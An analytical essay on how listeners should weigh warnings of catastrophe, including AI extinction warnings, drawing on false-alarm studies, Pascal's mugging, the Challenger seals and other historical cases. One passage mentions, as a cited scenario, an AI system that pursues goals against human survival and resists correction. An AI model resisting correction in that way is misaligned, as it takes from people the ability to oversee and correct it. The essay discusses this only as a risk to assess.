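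LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 20%. Participants whose computer adviser recommended salting at a 10% chance of frost made worse decisions than those whose adviser recommended it only at 20% or 30% and above. Raising the threshold to 40% did not improve decisions further. Showing participants the chance of frost along with the advice improved their decisions and increased their trust.

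Mueller complains that people who warn about AI now give probabilities, whereas earlier prophets were certain. These experiments suggest that after false alarms, listeners are more willing to act on warnings that give probabilities than on warnings that express certainty.

### Whether the weather evidence applies to a single catastrophe

A tornado warning comes from one agency and proves right or wrong within about an hour. AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and most have no deadline. Listeners who think the people giving these warnings have raised false alarms before may be counting forecasts that have not yet failed, or forecasts that other people made.

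Alerts can also lose their effect for reasons other than false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) reports that public alerts prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months of the war but became less effective over time. People may have grown used to a danger that was still real.

The evacuation siren in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, is a closer comparison because it warns of one event, the failure of a dam upstream. It has sounded falsely many times, and one resident told Nautilus that she and others now experience the cry-wolf effect. This is only one person's report, but it shows that repeated false alarms about a single disaster can weaken trust before it has happened.

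The case for warning less often is weaker when the disaster can happen only once. Since about 2012, American forecasters have reduced false alarms for tornadoes, but they have also missed more tornadoes and given shorter notice. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons sees merit in this tradeoff. Missing a few storms may save lives overall if people respond better to later warnings, but nobody would be left to respond after human extinction.

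Early false alarms could still reduce the response to a later true warning. Suppose someone raises ten false alarms before a true one, and each loses 5% of the remaining listeners. About 60% will respond to the true warning. Someone who waits for overwhelming evidence keeps every listener, but if that evidence has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the average response is 50%, so warning early is better. If each false alarm instead lost 10%, only about 35% would remain, and waiting would be better. Nobody has measured how many listeners are lost to false alarms about AI.

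## Discounting as a filter against cranks and Pascalian exploitation

False alarms can make people stop listening, but people also have a more deliberate reason to ignore some warnings. Checking a warning takes hours, while anyone can write one in minutes. A listener who took every alarm seriously would have no time for anything else. She would also be easy to exploit, because a stranger could get whatever he wanted by claiming that enough lives were at stake.

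### Many warnings and little time

Suppose an official receives 1,000 letters a year warning of disaster, and two of the warnings are true. A careful check takes ten hours and always gives the right answer. Catching a true warning in time saves the equivalent of 2,000 hours of work. If she checks every letter, she spends 10,000 hours to save 4,000, so she would do better to throw them all away unread.

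She could instead spend six minutes on each letter and carefully check only those that explain how the disaster would happen and answer the most obvious objection. If half of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones pass this test, she makes about 51 careful checks.

| Policy | Hours spent | True warnings caught | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 2 | −6,000 |
| Reject everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
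| Use the first test, then check | 610 | 1 | 1,390 |

The best policy depends on what share of the warnings are true. With these costs, she should reject every warning without reading it if fewer than about 0.6 in 1,000 are true, and check every warning if more than about 9 in 1,000 are. Between those rates, the first test is best.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for checking every letter, but only if she has the time. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she can check 200 letters chosen at random, which will include 0.4 true warnings on average. If she uses the first test instead, she finds one true warning and has almost 1,400 hours left. She could spend some of that time checking a random sample of the letters she rejected, to find out whether she is rejecting true warnings.

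The first test has to pass true warnings at a higher rate than false ones. Suppose she checks only letters from people who sound respectable, and such people send 5% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones. She then loses about 400 hours a year, which is worse than reading nothing. So a prejudice is a bad filter even for someone who cares only about saving time.

### Heuristics that almost always work

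In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Scott Alexander's examples of rules of thumb that are nearly always right and still useless. In one, a security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. They have always been the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a guard. If one noise in 1,000 is a robber, a guard who always says "no robbers" without looking is right about 999 of them. Another guard, who looks whenever a noise sounds like footsteps, might catch the robber and raise 20 false alarms. He would be right about only 980 noises, but he is the better guard to hire. The first guard's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 because he gives it whether or not there is a robber.

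Alexander also imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm, while others always say it is safe. She punishes false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, so after five hundred years only they remain, and nobody warns her successor of the eruption. An adviser who always says "safe" has a 96% chance of a perfect record over a forty-year career. A listener who is already 99.9% sure of safety may become 99.999% sure after several such advisers agree, although they have told her nothing new.

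Commentators who have dismissed every prophecy of doom since the 2012 Mayan calendar scare have been right each time, but their record is evidence about AI only if they would have reacted differently to a real danger.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander underrates the rock. In another of Alexander's examples, a doctor tells all her patients that nothing is wrong. Mowshowitz calculates that she might see 160,000 patients in her career and miss three fatal cancers, one of them untreatable. Finding the other two would mean examining 80,000 people for each life saved, with needless tests and treatments for some of them. He also doubts that such rules are right 99.9% of the time outside made-up examples. A sceptical columnist who has made one mistake would need 1,000 columns to reach that figure, or about ten years of writing two a week.

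These are good objections to checking everything, but the doctor's case depends on the size of the loss. Mowshowitz himself says the calculation is very different if the danger is an unsafe artificial general intelligence that kills everyone. One of his readers, a former lifeguard, estimated that someone was drowning in about 1 in 100,000 of his glances at the pool, so a lifeguard who was right only 99.9% of the time would have let children die.

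Mowshowitz also suggests ways for the queen to check whether her advisers are doing their job. She could estimate how often alarms should occur and become suspicious if none came for too long. She could set up three departments that do not talk to each other, and punish one that stayed silent when the other two gave a warning. She could have someone secretly leave strange-smelling material near the volcano and see who reported it. A newspaper or ministry could test its own filter similarly by mixing a few sound warnings about past disasters, with the names removed, into the letters it receives.

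### Generalists and particularists

Philosophers disagree about a similar filter for conspiracy theories. Generalists hold that something is wrong with such theories as a class, so people may distrust a new one before examining it. Particularists, including Dentith in *Some Conspiracy Theories* (2023), hold that people must judge each theory on its own evidence.

Quassim Cassam is the best-known critic of particularism. In 2016 he described Oliver, an invented character who thinks American officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and attributed the belief to gullibility, cynicism and prejudice. By 2019 Cassam considered such faults a side issue and described capitalised "Conspiracy Theories" as right-wing political propaganda. He called some particularists "conspiracy apologists". Dentith objects that Cassam's own account allows some ordinary conspiracy theories to be justified,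 and that these are the ones particularists defend.

Neil Levy disagrees with explanations like the one Cassam gave for Oliver. He argues in *Bad Beliefs* that most people who hold bad beliefs reach them through rational processes. If he is right, a filter that screens out irrational people will miss many false claims. In earlier work, Levy focused on whether a theory contradicts the relevant experts. That test gives little reason to dismiss AI warnings, because the experts are divided and some of the most prominent give the warnings themselves.

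Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that few philosophers call themselves generalists, and Cassam has not adopted the name either. Part of the dispute is about words. Boudry and Napolitano mention Pete Mandik, who accepts that it is rational to believe in the Watergate conspiracy but doesn't count that belief as a conspiracy theory. If people drop the label whenever a theory turns out to be true, none of the theories that keep it will have turned out to be true. The same could happen with "doomsayer" if people stop using it for anyone whose warning comes true. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that both sides are correct given what they mean by "conspiracy theory", but they also defend a version of the dispute that isn't only verbal.

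Many generalists now claim only that people should be sceptical of a conspiracy theory until they have looked at its merits. Dentith (2026) argued in a conference talk that no version of this claim is both true and important. On this argument, a weak suspicion may be reasonable but doesn't justify dismissing a theory, and the claim that people should hold a suspicion strong enough to justify dismissal is false.

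This argument overlooks that a low base rate can justify ignoring a claim without refuting it. The official with 1,000 letters may suspect only that about 2 of them are true. That doesn't refute any of the letters, but because her time is limited, it can justify leaving most of them unread. Dentith's argument does succeed against someone who dismisses a letter as nonsense without reading it. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, similarly complains that generalism prescribes what people should think before they have thought about it.

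Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Napolitano emphasises self-insulation, which means that believers explain away any evidence against their theory. Dentith accepts that generalists' criticisms can be useful guidelines for judging particular theories, so the two sides could agree to test warnings for self-insulation first. Warners would pass if they say what would change their minds, rather than treating every objection as proof of a cover-up.

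### Machine-written arguments

By 2026, anyone could have a language model write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion within minutes. Suppose the official now receives 10,000 letters a year, still with only two true warnings. Even with the first test, she would spend about 6,000 hours to save 2,000, so she should go back to rejecting everything unread. That test would also work less well if language models wrote false warnings that described a mechanism and answered the obvious objection.

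But language models can also help her read. If they cut the time for the first test to a hundredth and for the careful check to a tenth, without making it less reliable, she would spend only about 510 hours and save 2,000. Machine-written arguments therefore make filtering harder only where the time needed to write an argument falls faster than the time needed to check it. Computers can check a formal proof quickly, however long it is. Claims about how a future AI system will behave are much harder for them to check, and a language model may wrongly accept a bad argument that another one wrote.

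Good prose is much weaker evidence of effort than it used to be, so listeners have more reason to rely on things that are hard to fake, such as an experiment that others can repeat or Coxon's decision to give up his equity. They may also rely more on reputation, which would make it harder for an unknown person with a sound warning to get people to listen.

### Pascal's mugging

A filter also protects people from claims that are persuasive only because the stakes are enormous. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back many times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money. He is protected because his credence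 in the promise falls as the offer rises.

The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can create any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the day he gives up. Pascal believes in maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

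He made the mistake of settling on one credence for every promise, however large. In general, the expected gain from paying is

(credence in the promise × size of the promise) − cost of paying

Suppose Pascal's credence halves each time the promise grows tenfold. The expected value of the promise then grows fivefold at each step, so a large enough promise will make him pay. If his credence instead falls to a tenth each time, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If it falls by more than that, larger promises make the offer worse.

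Yudkowsky named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, where he explains why credence in a threat may not fall as fast as the threat grows. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a lower starting probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe. But a short description can pick out a vast number, such as a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A mugger can therefore make his threat enormously larger while hardly lengthening its description.

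### Four remedies

Robin Hanson proposed giving a claim a lower starting probability the more people one person could affect if it were true. If the probability falls in proportion to that number, the mugger cannot win by naming a bigger number. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could make people neglect such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention. An officer in charge of nuclear missiles, for example, really can affect hundreds of millions of people. In his original post, Yudkowsky also asks whether large things are in fact less likely. A similar penalty on hypotheses that would take a lot of computation to simulate would favor the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

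Another remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing is worth more than a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward is worth almost nothing. But Beckstead and Thomas point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that the value of helping people would then depend on how close the universe already was to the limit. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would have only trivial value. A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

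A third approach, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But people can divide any outcome into less probable ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and ignoring all of them would be absurd. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties.

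Even so, small risks can add up. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on each journey without a seat belt, and ignores any risk below 1 in a million. She will never wear a seat belt, even though her chance of dying over 50,000 journeys is about 0.5%. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, notes that it is hard to reject projects for protecting the long-term future because the probabilities are too small without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

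Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a fourth remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He applies shrinkage to claims about an action's value, moving them towards what experience suggests about actions in general. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims a value of X, but so roughly that the standard deviation of the error is also X. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives an adjusted value of

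X / (X² + 1)

The larger an ungrounded claim is, the less it should count. The table compares such a claim with an equally large one that rests on good evidence and so has an error with a standard deviation of only 1.

| Claimed value | Adjusted value, rough claim | Adjusted value, well-supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 |

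This is the most useful of the four remedies for someone judging a warning, because it depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the claim. But much of the result comes from Karnofsky's use of a bell-shaped distribution for the value of actions. Before any evidence is considered, this distribution puts the chance that an action has a value of 10 or more at less than 1 in 100 billion trillion. Ordinary life is a poor guide to how often such actions occur, since few people have had the chance to do something like inventing a vaccine. GiveWell also acknowledges that it is hard to say which actions belong in the comparison.

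Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, which helps him resist some muggings but not others.

### Why no rule is free of problems

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why it is difficult to refuse all gambles with tiny probabilities. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

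Someone who wants to avoid this must turn down one of the exchanges, and so refuse a reward that is ten times larger, or much larger than that, because it is 0.1% less likely. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid, and they call accepting every exchange reckless. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Another problem with recklessness is that a reckless person would give up any finite good for the smallest chance of an infinite one.

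*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people should accept gambles that offer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone who always refused such gambles might have to know how good life was in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today, even though nothing she does can affect it. She might also refuse a gamble while knowing that she would accept it whatever she learned about the past.

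These arguments show that every known rule for extreme cases gives some strange results. They do not show that Pascal should hand over his wallet, because he could reasonably find larger promises much less likely to be true. People also don't need to solve this problem to decide about a danger with a probability of 1% or even 0.1%, since every approach described here lets people take such risks seriously.

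### Whether AI warnings are Pascalian

Most estimates of the risk from AI are far too high to resemble Pascal's mugging. Hubinger's is a little over 10%, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave 0.12%, which is about 12 trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger.

High estimates are not enough by themselves, because a mugger could also say that there is a 10% chance he is telling the truth. Listeners should rely on their own credence after considering the evidence, and AI warnings give them much more to consider than the mugger's word. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause extinction. In one, people use it to make weapons. Researchers have already shown that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate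 thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival and resists correction. Each step of the argument for this second scenario may be wrong, but people can examine the steps and test some of them on existing systems.

Some arguments about AI and other threats to humanity are Pascalian, though. GiveWell reported meeting many people who said that charities working against extinction must be the best ones to support, given "any imaginable probability of success". Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, called it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses such reasoning to persuade a man in a pub without any magic, citing only plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that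 an everyday action could affect it.

The size of the risk also differs from the chance that one person's action will reduce it. Suppose the risk is 10% and a large safety programme would cut it to 9%. That is a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is not Pascalian for a government. A donor who pays a millionth of the programme's cost may have only a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing it. But a voter in a national election may face similar odds, and the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on such risks is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. The comparison is fair if there is good evidence that the whole programme would work. Without such evidence, the donor is relying mostly on the size of the stakes.

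### An estimate of one in a million

Suppose someone has considered the arguments and puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. If he thinks it worth spending $5 million to save a life, eliminating the risk would be worth $40 billion. He should support a testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, but not a halt to AI development that costs 1% of the world's annual output, which is more than $1 trillion.

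A warner might reply that extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives. If the listener counts them all, even his tiny estimate of the risk could justify the halt. The worry about Pascal's mugging becomes serious here, because the result would depend mainly on a number that nobody can check. The listener can agree that future people matter and still ask for evidence about how many there would be and whether a halt would protect them. He also has no reason to raise his estimate of the risk merely because someone has named larger stakes.

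Past doomsayers' mistakes are far too few to justify putting the risk from AI at one in a million. Under Laplace's rule, that would take about a million comparable failures. If someone who gives that estimate admits a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, he should raise his estimate to about one in 10,000. Removing the risk would then be worth $4 trillion even if he counted only people alive today, and a halt costing $1 trillion would be worthwhile if it removed more than a quarter of the risk.

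## Dismissed warners who were right, and the Galileo gambit

Anyone who rejects most warnings unread will sometimes reject a true one. Engineers doubted the space shuttle's seals before the *Challenger* disaster, and an analyst told American regulators for years that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud. People who defend AI warnings can cite such cases, just as sceptics cite Ehrlich. Whether the cases help them depends on why listeners dismissed these warners and what evidence was available at the time.

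### The *Challenger* seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The Online Ethics Center has published the memo.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-ring seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past some of the seals, and the engineers advised NASA not to launch below that earlier temperature. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's official report, records that NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone objected that gas had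 also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They withdrew the recommendation against launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

Better evidence was already in the flight records. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with seal damage and saw no link between temperature and damage, but a link appears when the flights without damage are included.

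| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If cold made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. Still, the managers had selected their cases by outcome, as people do when they list only failed prophecies.

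A base rate also misled NASA officials. Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that they often accepted earlier flights without failure as an argument for safety. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights could not settle the disagreement, since even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. Laplace's rule would have given the next flight a 1 in 26 chance of disaster.

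Commercial interest mattered too. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly blames "intense customer intimidation" by NASA. He and the head of engineering testified that NASA had in effect made them prove the launch was unsafe, when a contractor normally had to prove it was safe. Prejudice seems to have played little part, because the managers also rejected the same view from Boisjoly's fellow engineers.

Hindsight makes the Challenger warning look more precise than it was. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports that the Commission considered the accident predictable. But experts had told Thiokol's engineers that a leak would make the boosters explode at ignition, so when the shuttle cleared the tower, a colleague whispered to the engineer Roger Boisjoly that they had dodged a bullet. Feynman also pointed out that five of the seals held that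 day, so nobody could have proved in advance that cold would make them all fail.

The seals had worried people for years. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 objecting to the joint design, and in the earlier one he warned of "catastrophic failure". Someone who judged those memos at the end of 1985, after 23 flights without a disaster, would have called them false alarms.

### Madoff, the banks and asbestos

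Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, first wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about Bernard Madoff in 2000. He noted that Madoff had reported losses in only 3 months out of 87, while the stock market had fallen in 28, and that the market for stock options was too small for the strategy Madoff claimed to use. He sent a much longer memo in 2005. SEC staff investigated but found no fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

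The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had distrusted Markopolos partly because he was neither a Madoff employee nor an investor and might have wanted a reward. Rivals do make false accusations, so some distrust was reasonable. But the staff could have checked his claim by asking outside firms whether Madoff's trades had taken place, which would have exposed the fraud whatever Markopolos's motives were. They also gave too much credit to Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange.

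In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference of central bankers that bonuses were encouraging financial managers to take risks that paid well in most years and very badly in a few. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called his premise misguided and compared finance to transport, where he said faster travel had brought larger crashes but had clearly been worth it. Summers was arguing from the good record of past innovation, and his response can be explained without assuming any prejudice against Rajan, who had high status.

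The 2008 crisis supports Rajan less strongly than people often assume, because he had said that the probability of a meltdown might have risen but was still small. If one economist had put it at 5% and another at 1%, the crisis would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1. That is useful evidence, but it does not show that 5% was correct.

People ignored the danger of asbestos for much longer. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had sharp, glass-like particles and was harming workers. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of lung disease after working in an asbestos factory. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. The committee had some excuse for doubt, since this was one documented death and an unconfirmed report of nine others.

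That excuse no longer held by 1930, when a British government study found lung disease in about two thirds of the workers exposed for 20 years or more. Financial interest explains much of the later delay. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos company wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Britain didn't ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. Deane was one of the country's first women factory inspectors, and prejudice may have made officials less willing to listen to her, but we can't infer that from the outcome alone.

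### How many alleged false alarms were false

Asbestos is one of the cases in a 2001 European Environment Agency report. The agency's follow-up volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), says the original examined past hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* says the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared. This is a good way to study delay, but it cannot show how often credible warnings are right, because the editors started with dangers that had proved real.

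In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to study the opposite error, needless precaution. The editors had invited industry to submit examples but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called overreactions, most of them in a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They then compared each claim with later scientific reviews.

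| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

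Critics had called all 88 of these alarms false, yet nearly a third of the risks proved real. That is good evidence against trusting an unchecked list of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed only 4 of the 88 as false alarms, but more may have been mistaken, because they counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave "high confidence" that there was no such risk. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is false, but it does not count as a false alarm by this definition, because no government stopped recommending the vaccine.

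If all 11 unregulated alarms counted as false, 28 of the 43 warnings with a clear verdict would be true, a success rate of 65% instead of 88%. That would be too harsh, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Neither percentage is the base rate for health warnings in general, because the sample contains only warnings that critics had attacked.

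The verdicts are also disputable. Hansen and Tickner's chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that this paper's criteria label many uncertain risks "real" even when nobody has demonstrated harm. For instance, they treat regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Such criteria could classify an imaginary danger as real. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers therefore goes beyond the evidence. It would also require a comparable count of the missed dangers.

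The 1976 swine flu scare shows how credible a false alarm can be. Early that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and officials halted the programme because vaccinated people seemed more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

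One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. He too was a dissenter who proved right, although he argued for less precaution. Hansen and Tickner doubt that mass vaccination was an obvious mistake given what people knew then, since a real pandemic could have killed millions.

### The Galileo gambit

People who cite vindicated warners sometimes commit the Galileo gambit, the fallacy of inferring that someone is right because people ridicule them, as people ridiculed some great discoverers. In *The Galileo Gambit*, Orac (2017) complains that quacks compare themselves to Galileo or to Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The blogger A MLM Skeptic (2015) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's answer that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they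 also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

Columbus is a doubtful example of someone who was dismissed but right. His critics were right that Asia lay much farther west than he thought, and he survived the mistake because America lay in between.

The Galileo gambit fails because even if most warners who were right were ridiculed, ridicule need not be evidence that a warner is right. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 warners are right, and that people ridicule 8 of those 10 and 950 of the other 990. Then only 8 of the 958 ridiculed warners are right, or about 0.8%, compared with 1% of all warners.

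| | Ridiculed | Not ridiculed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | 950 | 40 | 990 |
| Share who are right | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1% |

Someone who studies only the warners who were right will find that 80% of them were ridiculed, and may conclude that ridicule is a sign of being right. But only 8 of the 958 ridiculed warners are right, or 0.8%. People who use the Galileo gambit confuse the share of right warners who are ridiculed with the share of ridiculed warners who are right.

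Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating ridicule as proof of error. This judgement will be correct for 99.2% of ridiculed warners, but 99% of all warners are wrong, so ridicule should lower the chance that a warner is right only from 1% to 0.8%. A listener who ignored every ridiculed warner would also miss eight of the ten true warnings.

Ridicule is more informative when it comes from people who have examined the argument. If they ridiculed only one of the 10 warners who were right but still ridiculed 950 of the others, a ridiculed warner would have about a 0.1% chance of being right, compared with 18% for one who escaped ridicule. An editorial that calls AI warners a cult without discussing how AI works is much closer to indiscriminate ridicule.

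### Ridicule without a good rebuttal

Some people who worry about AI make a more careful argument. They say that critics mock the case for catastrophe without offering a good rebuttal, and they ask how often arguments treated this way have turned out to be right. Nobody appears to have counted. A fair count would have to include forgotten arguments that were mocked, received no good rebuttal and were still false.

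The lack of a rebuttal is some evidence that an argument is true, but critics often don't bother to answer claims they find absurd. If they publish convincing rebuttals of 60% of false arguments and, by mistake, 10% of true ones, the lack of a rebuttal multiplies the odds that an argument is true by 2.25. This raises a credence of 1% to about 2.2%.

A cogent argument can also fail in a way that critics did not identify. During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that humanity faced three possibilities: extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None has come about, and his argument failed because he overlooked other ways to survive. The anthropic shadow does not explain this failure, because people could have survived under barbarism or a world government to see that he was right.

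### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In their book *Warnings*, the national security experts Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy try to identify credible warners in advance, calling them Cassandras after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to Shelf Awareness (2017), the book has seven case studies of accurate predictions, including warnings that the SEC did not believe, and also examines current risks such as powerful AI.

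Big Think describes a Cassandra as an expert with strong data whom other experts dismiss. In a Big Think interview, Clarke says that he and Eddy apply criteria about the warner, the decision maker, the issue and the critics. According to MIT News, he told an MIT audience that Cassandras typically hand their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. He also described "first occurrence syndrome", in which people ignore a danger because nothing like it has happened before.

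These are sensible things to look for, but we can't tell how well they work by looking only at seven warners who were right. Suppose 90% of the warners who prove right are experts with strong data. If 30% of those who prove wrong are also experts with strong data, finding these traits in a warner should raise a listener's credence in the warning from 1% to about 3%. If the figure is 80%, the credence should hardly change. Clarke and Eddy would need to study failed warners to know which figure is closer to the truth. Ehrlich, a biologist with population data whom many economists dismissed, fits much of the description.

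First occurrence syndrome has the same limitation. Human extinction would certainly be a first occurrence, but so would every imaginary disaster.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) judges the authors better than average at choosing warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they explained how. A reader who applies their criteria may therefore not choose as well. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke proposes that governments appoint a small group of officials to find such warnings. This seems worthwhile if the group also records its mistakes. He goes too far in saying that the experts in the book's studies of possible future disasters are "very likely to be right".

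### Features visible beforehand

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample. He took 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected before many of the outcomes were clear, and reassessed them decades later. *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to predictions of extinction, but the record looks different when the warnings are about specific hazards and nobody picks them for having failed.

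Mazur found two features that usually separated true warnings from false ones at the outset. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or citizens' group. They were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. Hype did not distinguish the two, so the amount of attention a warning attracts is a poor reason to believe or dismiss it.

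Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was one important exception. She wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her warning followed both a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. The sample is small and leaves out warnings that never became public controversies, such as Ray's memos. According to a review quoted by Routledge, no comparable study exists of correct warnings that people neither hyped nor heeded.

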